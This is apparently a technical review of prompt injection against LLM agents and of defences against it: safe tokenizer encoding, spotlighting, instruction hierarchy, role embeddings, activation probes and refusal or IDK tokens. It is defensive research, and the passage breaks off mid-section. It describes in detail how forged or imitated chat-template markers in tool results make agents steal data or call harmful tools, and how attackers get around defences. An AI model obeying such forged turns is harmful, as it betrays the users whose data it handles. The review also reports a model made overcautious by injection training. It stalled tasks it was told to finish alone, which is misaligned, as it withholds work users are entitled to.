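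Website logs record text that visitors send, such as the name of the browser. A visitor can put escape sequences, which terminals treat as commands, in that name, and the terminal carries them out when an administrator prints the log to the screen. The visitor could use this to hide the line that recorded the visit. On some older terminals, one sequence set the window's title and another made the terminal send the title back as though somebody had typed it. A visitor could set the title to a command and then request the title, which would place the command at the administrator's prompt, where it would run if the administrator pressed Enter.

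Terminal makers responded by disabling title reports by default, which removed the most dangerous command and left the others working. Many programs that display files now escape control characters, so the administrator sees a harmless visible code. Some of these programs have an option that lets colour sequences through and escapes all other control sequences. An AI assistant that runs in a terminal needs the same filter on its output, because a web page it quotes may contain escape sequences.

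### What each repair needs from the parser

The repairs fall into five types, and the parser has to do something different for each.

| Repair | Example | What the parser must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping | Doubled apostrophes in SQL, doubled full stops in mail | Undo the escaping by the same rules that the writer used | Writer and parser disagree about which characters are special |
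| Declared length | BDAT | Count, and never search the counted text for commands | The count is wrong, or two parsers use different counts |
| Timing guard | The modem's second of silence | Measure gaps, on a path that preserves them | The attacker controls the timing as well as the characters |
| Separate channel | SQL parameters, the modem's hang-up wire | Take commands from one input only | Some program copies content into the command input |
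| Authentication | The check on a mail server's address | Verify, before acting, that this sender may give this command | The proof covers the connection and not the individual command |

Timing guards have no counterpart inside a language model, because the model receives a sequence of tokens with no time gaps to measure. The other four methods carry over wherever a conventional program reads the signal. The tokenizer can encode outside text without producing reserved tokens. The application can set each message's role from its own records, and the serving program can end a reply when a specific token ID appears instead of searching for a string.

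Failures similar to mail smuggling also occur in AI systems. A filter that removes forged markers has to recognize the same markers as the tokenizer, just as two mail servers have to use the same rule for where a message ends. In Carlini's case, GPT-4 wrote an end-of-document token and kept generating text, apparently because the serving program was checking for a different token. A check on the origin of tool calls would pass the call that forwards Maria's invoices, just as Fastmail's check passed the forged email.

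### Why a model cannot parse its way out

These measures protect the markers, but the model still has to read the text between them. Schneier groups prompt injection with SQL injection and telephone fraud because in all three, data and control share a path. But he does not think language models can adopt the telephone companies' solution of separating the two. A language model is useful because what it reads changes what it does, so a design that removed this influence would remove the usefulness too. He expects piecemeal defences, because developers can block any attack they know of but can never list all the variants.

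Schneier overstates when he writes that language models modify themselves in response to their input. Training changes a model's stored parameters, but reading a prompt normally doesn't. His argument depends only on the weaker, true claim that each part of a prompt can affect how the model processes the rest.

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a Microsoft paper about marking outside text so that a model can recognise it, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) draw the telephone comparison in more detail. They argue that language models are worse off than the early networks, because control tones had their own frequencies while a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of token. This slightly overstates how separate the tones were, since ordinary speech sometimes triggered Bell's receivers. But an exchange had only a few tones to detect,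 whereas almost any sentence can work as an instruction to a model.

Hines and colleagues would like a model that takes control tokens through a second input and follows instructions only from that input. They concede that there is no straightforward way to build one with current architectures. They compare their marking method to in-band tones at a separate frequency. Such tones reduce accidental interference but do not reliably stop someone who imitates them.

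David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because an engineer who takes it literally will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, install something marketed as one and consider the problem solved. He thinks there may never be an equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark the data or try to detect attacks, but all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a system that has none built in. He recommends limiting the damage with conventional safeguards on what the system can do, and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. He suggests that an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

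He and Schneier agree on the facts. The comparison helps identify where attacks come from, but it is a poor guide to how well a defence will work, because a parser's code enforces the boundary between commands and data, while a model only learns that boundary in training.

The parameterised query sends Tom's text to a routine that compares it with supplier names and never passes it to the SQL interpreter. An engineer can therefore read the code and confirm that nothing Tom types will run as SQL. A language model, however, processes the developer's instructions, the role markers and a stranger's email through the same calculations. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it usually ignores orders in the email, but nobody can yet read those parameters and confirm that it always will.

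That leaves testing. Suppose a developer sends an assistant 1,000 hostile emails and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 independent failures would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this holds only for emails like the ones in the test, and an attacker can write a different kind.

Parsers have flaws too, and the mail flaw went unexploited for decades. But once an engineer corrects the rule, the correction applies to every message the parser reads, whereas a model trained to resist one wording of an attack may still follow the same attack worded differently.

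SQL developers also have the advantage of knowing in advance which text is data. Nothing in a supplier's name should ever act as a command. The line is much less clear in Maria's mailbox, because the stranger's email contains one request the assistant should act on and one it should not. Preventing the assistant from acting on anything in the email would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing the job Maria gave it.

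### A refusal has to depend on the request

The result of a parameterised query also depends on its content, because the supplier's name determines which rows come back. But the query fixes in advance how the database will use the name. The database compares it with another string, and no name can change that comparison into a different operation. Some refusals can work this way, like the bank's check of a transfer against a limit.

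Most refusals depend on what the request says. For example, a chemical supplier might have an assistant that answers questions about its products. Whether the assistant should explain how two of them react depends on what the customer asks and perhaps on the purpose, and the customer writes the text that describes both. A system that never read the request could refuse everyone, refuse no one, or decide by the customer's user account, but it could not distinguish a question about safe storage from one about making a poison gas.

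The supplier can still separate the later stages by having a conventional program copy a checking model's verdict, ALLOW or REFUSE, into a field that the website reads. Asking for a story in which a shopkeeper refuses a sale will not change the field. But as with the bank's server, the field only passes on the model's verdict, so a customer who falsely claims to be a safety inspector may still get ALLOW.

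The supplier can narrow this gap by taking some facts from outside the question. If only licensed laboratories may receive certain answers, the program can look up the licence in the company's records, as the bank's program looks up a transfer limit. The program still has to work out what the question means from the question itself, so the customer keeps some influence over the decision however the system encodes and delivers it.

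## Stopping input text from passing as a control marker

The chat template separates Maria's words from the stranger's email with reserved tokens, so an application should first prevent any text in the email from becoming one. This step happens in the tokenizer, a conventional program, so an engineer can get it completely right. But a model may also act on an imitation marker spelled in ordinary tokens. Developers have tried to counter imitations by marking outside text, training models differently and monitoring their internal activations.

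### Encoding outside text without reserved tokens

A chat model's tokenizer usually makes two passes. It first searches the text for exact matches to entries in a table of added tokens, which includes the control markers, and replaces each match with one token number. It then splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. The first pass is needed to convert the template's own markers, but common software joins the template and the messages into a single string before tokenizing. The tokenizer therefore converts markers in the email too, and one that the stranger typed gets the same number as a genuine one.

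From the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public repository, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could load safely. In all 256, some text in a user's message produced a reserved token.

The usual advice is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers that encodes control markers in text as ordinary characters. The option affects only tokens that the model's configuration declares "special", and developers often don't give that label to the tags around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. With the option on, Yang and colleagues could still forge a control token in 56.6% of the tokenizers, including 85% for Qwen's models and 72% for DeepSeek's, but none for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

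In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan and colleagues report a similar census of the 400 most downloaded chat models, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 models, the option left tool or reasoning tags open to forgery. An assistant that reads strangers' emails depends on tool tags to mark where a tool's output ends. Developers can check their own tokenizer by encoding the text of each added token with the option on. If the result is a single number, an outsider can still forge that token.

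A safer method is to encode trusted and untrusted text separately. The application copies the tokenizer, empties the copy's table of added tokens, and uses the copy to encode all untrusted text. It then joins the two sets of token numbers directly. If it instead converted the tokens back into text and tokenized the whole prompt again, the tokenizer would turn a forged marker into the reserved token.

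Zhan and colleagues warn against calling the tokenizer's inner splitting routine directly, which some developers might do to avoid the table. This also skips the steps that prepare the text, so the result loses leading spaces and emoji. Developers could miss the problem because they would probably test the plain characters of a control marker, where the result looks correct. For Kimi-K2, the encoder also has to exclude the tool markers by number because they are part of the ordinary vocabulary.

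Yang and colleagues' method also covers the template. Their program fills the template with placeholders instead of messages, finds the markers that come from the template itself, and inserts their token numbers directly. Everything else goes through the tokenizer with the empty table. The method guarantees that the encoder never produces a reserved token from any text. The researchers also tried 16,415 altered spellings of control markers. Of these, 27.3% produced a reserved token by default, 5.1% did with the Hugging Face option, and none did with the new method.

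This protects markers much as a parameterised query protects a database, and it has almost no downside. Text without control markers produces the same tokens as before, and Zhan and colleagues found no changed token in 545 ordinary tool outputs.

Filters that delete or replace forged markers interfere with legitimate work more than the safe encoder does, because some people need to discuss the markers. Yang and colleagues gave models 200 tasks such as copying, counting or redacting the markers in a log. Models got 8.5% right with no defence, partly because copying a marker could end the reply. They got 2.2% right when a filter deleted the markers, 23.0% when it replaced them with a placeholder, and 59.9% with the safe encoder.

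### How much authority a reserved token carries

Zhan and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains when a forged marker becomes a reserved token. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives a model a user's task and a simulated tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The instruction is to call a harmful tool in "direct harm" cases and to send the user's data to the attacker in "data stealing" cases. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool the attacker named.

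The forged text closes the tool result, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction and then reopens a user turn. The researchers gave each model this text in two encodings that look identical in the logs. The *reserved* version encodes the forged markers as reserved tokens, and the *split* version encodes them as ordinary tokens.

Splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. The researchers therefore made a *matched* version, which keeps the reserved tokens but breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt is as long as the split version. The value of the reserved tokens is the difference in attack success rate (ASR):

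> gap = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

They ran 400 cases of each type on models from four families.

| Model | Attack | Matched | Split | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 66 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 59 |
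| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | Less than 1 |

Safe encoding lowered the attack's success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four families. The matched version was always within 1.7 points of the reserved version, so the extra tokens made little difference.

Qwen3-8B was the exception because it recognised the forged turn from its spelling. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker reduced the attack's success by 39 points on this model and by at most 10 on the others. The model also seems to have identified the forged turn in its written reasoning. With reasoning off, the split attack's direct-harm rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap grew to 50 points.

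An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found no effect on Qwen3-8B. They measured the probability the model assigned to the attacker's tool call, and splitting the markers lowered it only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result but point out that the probability started too high to fall much. The same measure dropped by 40 points on Llama.

The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, where it was 10 points on Qwen3-8B and 7 on the larger Qwen3-32B. In this benchmark, an assistant completes tasks over several turns in simulated settings such as a bank or an office. An attack counts as successful only if it reaches its goal after the tools have run.

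To find out why reserved tokens have this effect, the researchers left the forged markers in place on Llama but replaced their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them. The attack succeeded 58.4% of the time when they used the average embedding of the marker's ordinary pieces. It succeeded 98.4% of the time when they used the embedding of the closest single ordinary token, the same rate as with the marker's real embedding.

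An attacker can get around safe encoding by replacing each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar embedding. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model against the safe encoder, chose the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. On Llama it succeeded in 92.2% of cases, compared with 98.0% for the best attack without the defence. On GLM-4.5 the figures were 70.4% and 72.0%. Safe encoding therefore blocks literal copies of the markers, but on these models it gives little protection against someone who can download the weights and search for substitutes.

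Reserved tokens appear to get their authority from training on conversations. In three pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version favoured reserved markers more than the untuned version did. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat the tokens' embeddings as the start of a new turn with instructions, because in training the tokens appear only at real turn boundaries.

### Imitation markers made of ordinary text

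Several research groups have shown that injections and other attacks become more effective when they copy a model's chat format. Edelman and colleagues tested how well this works without reserved tokens, mostly on commercial models. They assumed an attacker could put text into a tool result, and the tokenizer split every forged marker into ordinary tokens.

Their first test used AgentDojo's office tasks. For each model, they drew over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. In the control runs, the user asked for the attacker's task after the user's task was done. In the injection runs, the user never asked for it, but a tool result contained a fake continuation of the conversation in which the user appeared to ask.

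| Model | Injection-to-control ratio | Did the task when the injection asked | Did the task when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error. Its attack success rate was 29.7%, and it complied about as often when the real user asked. The model showed no sign of telling the two apart, so the low rate isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

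Many of AgentDojo's attack tasks are plainly suspicious, so the researchers built a simpler testbed. It has 24 tasks across bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and any task can serve as the user's or the attacker's. One task is to read an email and add the meeting it mentions to a calendar. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and in over 98% of cases on Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded in only 72.5% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it had almost always worked on that model in AgentDojo.

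These tests assume the attacker can write any characters into a tool result. Real tools often return structured formats such as JSON or YAML, and the software that produces them may escape quotation marks and line breaks, which makes a conversation's layout harder to imitate. With AgentDojo's usual YAML format, the attack failed on Opus 5 but still reached a ratio of 87% on GPT-5.4. With JSON and escaped characters, the ratio was 83% on GPT-5.4 and 84% on Opus 5. Escaping the output is worth doing, but it did not reliably stop the attack.

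Edelman and colleagues then asked models whether a given passage came from a tool. In one version, a single message contained text copied from several speakers, so its style pointed to the wrong role. In another, every message held random web text, so style gave no information, but imitation markers suggested a false boundary. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading style but failed on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes about style. The results depended on how the question was worded, so they don't give a stable profile of either model. They help explain why a full imitation, which copies both the user's style and the format's structure, succeeded against every model.

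Training Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of misleading clue did little to protect it against the other. Before this training, the model answered wrongly in every attacked conversation. After training on misleading style, it answered correctly in all new cases of that kind but still failed every time on imitations of Qwen's own markers. After training on imitation markers, it answered correctly in all new cases with imitations but still failed every time on misleading style.

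A very small model trained on artificial conversations behaved similarly. Once it had learned to ignore misleading style, it relied on the latest role name that followed anything resembling a marker, real or fake. The researchers proved that even a two-layer model can represent the correct rule, which considers only reserved tokens, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

### Why imitations work if reserved tokens carry so much authority

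Zhan and colleagues attribute most of the attack's strength to reserved tokens on three of their four families, while Edelman and colleagues succeed without them. These findings are compatible because Zhan and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses when forged markers become ordinary tokens, while Edelman and colleagues measured how much an attacker can still do afterwards. All the attacks by Edelman and colleagues belong in the "split" column of the earlier table, where success rates already range from 11% to 90%.

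The attacks also differed in wording. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed piece of forged text per family for most of their tests, while Edelman and colleagues imitated a longer exchange between the user and the assistant. Zhan and colleagues also tried a forged assistant reply followed by a forged user turn, which succeeded about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B with or without reserved tokens. On Llama, the same text still left a 55-point gap between attacks with and without reserved tokens, so better wording does not replace the reserved token on every model.

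Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the markers' appearance from that of the reserved tokens themselves. They asked five open-weight models to classify texts or answer questions about them, and added an instruction to print a certain code instead. The models followed the added instruction 62.4% of the time when it appeared alone, 92.8% when imitation markers preceded it, and 99.9% when real reserved tokens did. The markers' appearance thus added about 30 points. The reserved tokens added only 7 more, but the imitations already worked so well that little further increase was possible.

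The result changed when the researchers warned the model in the system message to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model, with the warning | Instruction alone | Imitation markers | Real reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
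| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions, but attacks using real reserved tokens got past it almost every time. On GPT-OSS-20B, the warning had no effect, so the attacker did not need any marker. Reserved tokens matter most when another defence already stops weaker attacks.

Reserved tokens can also matter more for some roles than for others. On Qwen3.8-27B, with the warning in place, forged tool results succeeded in 53.4% of cases with real reserved tokens and 0.7% with ordinary ones. But without the warning, safe encoding raised the average success rate of forged system turns from 46.9% to 68.0%. With real tokens, this attack puts the instruction in a separate system turn and then opens an empty user turn. With ordinary tokens, the instruction stays inside the message the model is answering, which may be why models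 followed it more often.

A developer should still use the safe encoder, since it adds almost no overhead and removes the strongest version of several attacks. But the encoder only guarantees which tokens the model receives. To estimate how often an outsider can pass as the user, the developer has to test imitation markers on that model, in the format its tools return.

### Marking untrusted text

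Developers who cannot retrain a model can change the form of the outside text they give it. *Spotlighting*, the method that Hines and colleagues compared to signalling tones, has three forms, each explained to the model in the system message. *Delimiting* puts symbols before and after the text. *Datamarking* puts a symbol between all the words. *Encoding* converts the text to another notation, such as base64, which the model must decode.

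Hines and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% in summaries, and encoding cut it to zero in summaries and 1.8% in question answering. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed adequately.

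The researchers advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can write the closing one. For datamarking, they suggested a new random marker for each request. If the marker has five characters from a set of 20, an attacker has a 1 in 3.2 million (20⁵) chance of guessing it. A random marker is hard to forge, but the model still has to use it correctly.

Spotlighting protected much less well in Google's later tests. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They used three automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an injection and keep the most effective versions. Each method tried to make Gemini 2.0 copy a user's passport number into a calendar event that the attacker could read. Without a defence, the best injection from each method succeeded in 97% to 100% of test conversations. Spotlighting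 reduced this to 18%, 13% and 75% when the injections had been refined on an undefended model, but only to 82%, 65% and 82% when they had been refined against spotlighting itself.

Experiments on the earlier Gemini 1.5 suggest why an attacker can adapt so easily. Google's version inserted a control token every eight characters, and Shi and colleagues concluded that it worked mainly by breaking the attack's words into unfamiliar pieces. That makes a particular injection harder to read as an order, but it doesn't train the model to identify who wrote the text. They expected the method to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

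A plain warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, did better. With it, the best adapted attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded in 10.8% of cases. But the warning closely fits the passport test. It could also stop an assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to, and it doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as deleting files.

### Training models to rank and resist instructions

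A model trained to follow an *instruction hierarchy* learns that, when instructions conflict, the developer's take priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result. Wallace and colleagues proposed training models this way in 2024, and Edelman and colleagues describe it as normal for current assistants. The *Model Spec* contains a similar ranking.

This training addresses open injection, in which a web page contains an instruction to ignore the user. Imitation markers hide the conflict between the page and the user by making the page's instruction appear to come from the user. A model that follows the hierarchy faithfully will then obey it, so the hierarchy can only be as reliable as the model's ability to identify who wrote each instruction.

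Developers can also train a model on successful attacks paired with the correct responses, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues then optimised their automated attacks against the new model. The best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar, a tool missing from the training data, and 53.6% of the time through email, which the training had covered. Adding the warning about private information cut the calendar rate to 6.2%, lower than either defence achieved alone.

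Such training can also make an assistant too suspicious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to change a password and found the verification code through its tools. Before it was trained against injections, the model used the code and finished the task. After the training, it stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to complete the task on its own. A model like this might read the question about Thursday in Maria's mailbox and not answer it.

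Dhouib and colleagues think the training examples cause this problem. They repeatedly penalise models for following directions in tool results and seldom reward them for using legitimate ones. Their alternative starts with a frozen copy of the model, which solves tasks in clean conversations, many of which require it to act on something a tool returned. A second copy then sees either the same conversation or a version with an injection, and learns to respond as the frozen copy did. At each position *i* in the response, training minimises

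> D(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for the next token in the clean conversation, *p*ᵢ is the second copy's distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The model learns to disregard only the injection, because the legitimate parts of the tool result appear in both versions.

On AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate of a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell by only one percentage point. An older training method, SecAlign++, resisted attacks equally well, but task completion fell by seven points. But the attacks were static, meaning they were written without regard to the defended model. Gemini 2.5 looked much safer on static attacks than it turned out to be, so the 1.0% shows resistance to known attacks and may be weak evidence of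 resistance to a determined attacker.

### Adding the role to every token

An application can always identify which text came from a tool, but a chat template marks this only at the start and end of each message. *Role embeddings* mark it on every token. Before the model processes a token, the serving software adds a second list of numbers representing its writer's role. The same word is therefore represented differently when it comes from Maria than when it comes from the stranger. The stranger can choose the words but cannot change their role embeddings, so the label itself is out-of-band.

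The model still has to learn how to use the label, which requires retraining. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one model that differed only in this respect. One had no role information in its embeddings. Another used instructional segment embedding (ISE), which adds a role embedding to each token. The third used ASIDE, a design that represents instructions and data with separate embeddings. These are the results with an ordinary tokenizer:

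| Measure | No role information | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Attack success, instruction alone | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, forged system turn | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped almost every attack, including those with real reserved tokens, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 11 points. ISE kept most of its accuracy but stopped fewer attacks. Combining ISE with the safe encoder cut forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%, so defences that help on their own can interfere with each other when combined.

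The comparison covers only one base model and fixed attacks. Still, the result is encouraging, because labeling every token nearly eliminated imitations that the template's markers could not stop. It is unclear whether developers can get this protection without the loss of accuracy, and those who use a model through a commercial service cannot add role embeddings themselves.

### Detecting a misattributed role

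Because the application knows who wrote each passage, it can also check whether the model has attributed it correctly. Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of an earlier message to the model and asking whether the user had sent it. This detected every successful injection on two open-weight models when the attacker didn't try to evade the check. But when the injection also told the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to zero on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B. Asking the question also adds computing time to every check.

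They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations at each token and estimate whether the model treats that token as part of a tool result. If a probe classifies any part of a real tool result as something else, the system raises an alarm. The training conversations contained no attacks and had realistic turns and markers filled with random tokens, so the probes could not learn to rely on a speaker's style.

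In tests on new attacks, the probes detected more than 99% of injections with no false alarms, including injections that told the model to lie about the source. They outperformed probes trained directly on examples of injections. The tests counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable for an alarm meant to catch successful impersonation.

If the true rate of false alarms were 0.14%, the 2,156 clean conversations in the test data would have about a 5% chance of producing none. A service with 10,000 clean conversations a day could therefore have up to about 14 false alarms a day, or more if its conversations differ from the test data. The attacks ranged from imitated style to complete imitation markers, but they were fixed in advance. An attacker who can run the same open-weight model might search for text that fools the model without triggering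 the probe, much as Zhan and colleagues searched for substitutes for reserved tokens.

Only someone with access to the model's activations can run such a probe, so users of commercial services depend on the provider to do it. Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, according to Edelman and colleagues. Their own probe detects only impersonation. If the stranger asks for the invoices without impersonating anyone and the assistant forwards them, the model may have identified the writer correctly throughout, in which case the probe would not flag the request.

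## Giving refusal and abstention their own tokens

Most reserved tokens mark roles and turns, but developers can also train a model to write one when it refuses a request or does not know an answer. The application then checks for a single token ID instead of interpreting a sentence.

### Why a sentence makes a poor signal

Programs that look for refusals in prose rely on the model's usual wording. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing chat agents, reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first word was "Here", at 0.26. "I" is therefore a fair sign of refusal for this model, but a harmless reply can also start with it, as in "I recommend". *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a broader version of this method, which adds up the probabilities of several refusal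 phrases at the start of the reply.

Abstentions take more work to find. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) collected opening words from ten models and had annotators judge which ones began an abstention, producing a list of 17 tokens. The annotators agreed on 98.3% of cases. But some replies started as an answer and then turned into an abstention, so their first word wrongly marked them as answers.

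The wording of a refusal can also change while the decision to refuse stays the same. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B while it answered questions about itself. The model still refused, but its use of words about unsafe content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A program that sorted refusals by vocabulary would have misclassified the reason for these refusals.

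With a reserved token, a program can count refusals exactly. The server can also read the token's probability before the model writes anything and compare it with a threshold. It can then delete the token so the user sees only ordinary text.

### Refusal tokens and a worked threshold

Jain and colleagues proposed *refusal tokens* in 2024. In their training data, each reply starts with a token that indicates whether a refusal or an answer follows, and the model learns to write the token first and then a matching reply. In a second version, each category of refusal has its own token. Developers who wanted a different refusal rate had previously trained another model on a different mix of examples. With the token, they can change a threshold τ:

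> refuse if p(refusal token | conversation) > τ

Suppose a customer asks the chemical supplier's assistant how two products react, and the refusal token has a probability of 0.30 at the start of the reply. The supplier might set the threshold at 0.20 for anonymous visitors, so that the assistant refuses, and at 0.50 for licensed laboratories, so that it answers. As *Do Stop Me Now* points out, a single pass through the model gives the probability, so the supplier can try many thresholds on old requests without generating any replies.

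The threshold also removes randomness from refusal. Software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a request with a refusal probability of 0.90 is answered one time in ten. A customer who sends it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one answer. With a threshold of 0.50, the model refuses the same wording every time.

The figure of 0.30 reflects how often similar requests led to refusals in the training data, not a 30% chance that the request is harmful. The supplier therefore has to choose the threshold by testing it on both requests the model should decline and requests it should answer. A lower threshold catches more of the first kind but wrongly refuses more of the second. Jain and colleagues evaluated their method on CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, for reasons from missing information to safety, along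 with similar-looking requests that it should answer.

A follow-up paper, *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026), finds that training Llama 3 8B with category tokens also creates a separate direction in the model's activations for each category. The researchers used these directions to strengthen or weaken particular kinds of refusal, and used a small probe to determine when to intervene. A developer can therefore train with the tokens and then control refusals without relying on the model to output the tokens.

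### A token for not knowing

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "IDK" token that a model should produce where it would otherwise make a factual mistake. Their training needs no labelled questions. The model reads ordinary text and predicts each next token. When its likeliest prediction is wrong, the training target moves partly from the correct token to the IDK token. The share that moves is

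> λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(likeliest token))

If the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at a probability of 0.60 and "France" at 0.15, then λ, the share of the training target given to IDK, is ½ × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375. The other 62.5% of the target stays on "France", so the model still learns the fact. When the model's most likely prediction is correct, λ is zero and an extra penalty discourages it from giving IDK any probability. Without the factor of ½ and the penalty, the model learned to predict IDK nearly everywhere. The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, broke down even with both safeguards.

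The largest model in the study was Mistral-7B, from 2023. The table compares it before and after training on another billion tokens. The share of questions answered can be calculated from the other two results.

| Test | Correct before | Questions answered after | Correct among answers after | Correct among all questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 74% | 88.5% | 65.5% |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 57% | 71.1% | 40.6% |
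| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 62% | 72.0% | 44.3% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72% | 72.5% | 52.0% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 26% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave many fewer wrong answers with no net loss of correct ones. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it lost more than 40% of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of knowledge small, which is true of four of the five tests but not of PopQA.

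They also tried a method that needs no new token, in which the original model answers several times and abstains if the answers disagree in meaning. Its precision was within four points of the IDK model's on four tests and nine points lower on PopQA. The token's main advantage may therefore be that it takes less compute, since the model answers only once.

A program that counts IDK tokens would still miss some abstentions. In 16% of a sample of 200 replies without the correct answer, the trained Mistral model had written something like "unknown" or "mystery". The token can also appear where it isn't useful. When the researchers tested summaries, they had the software ignore the token because it was likely to appear somewhere in any long text. The training covers every next token, including places where several words would do equally well, so the token can reflect uncertainty about phrasing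 as well as facts. They suggest limiting the training to names and other factual words.

A later study, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), moved the token to the end of the answer. It reports that a model that writes the token first commits itself before it has worked out an answer, and that the model performs better overall when it writes the token last. For safety refusals, the end is a worse place because the model has already written the harmful text by then. A server could hold back the whole reply until the token arrives, but then users could not see the text as the model writes it.

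Other training methods reward the choice between answering and abstaining, and do not need a special token. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes one called TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors.

### A flag that can appear anywhere in a reply

Refusal tokens mark what the model does, while the *red flag token* marks harmful content, including in a reply where the model has failed to refuse. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small models from 2024 to produce this token at any point where their own reply is harmful or about to become harmful. For the token, they used one of the unused reserved entries already in each model's vocabulary.

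For training they needed harmful replies, which they got by disabling refusal in the models and sampling 32 answers to each request in the training set of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The program picks a position in the harmful reply, usually near the start, and inserts the flag there. Training then minimises a loss with three parts:

> loss = 3 × C + 1 × D₁ + 8 × D₂

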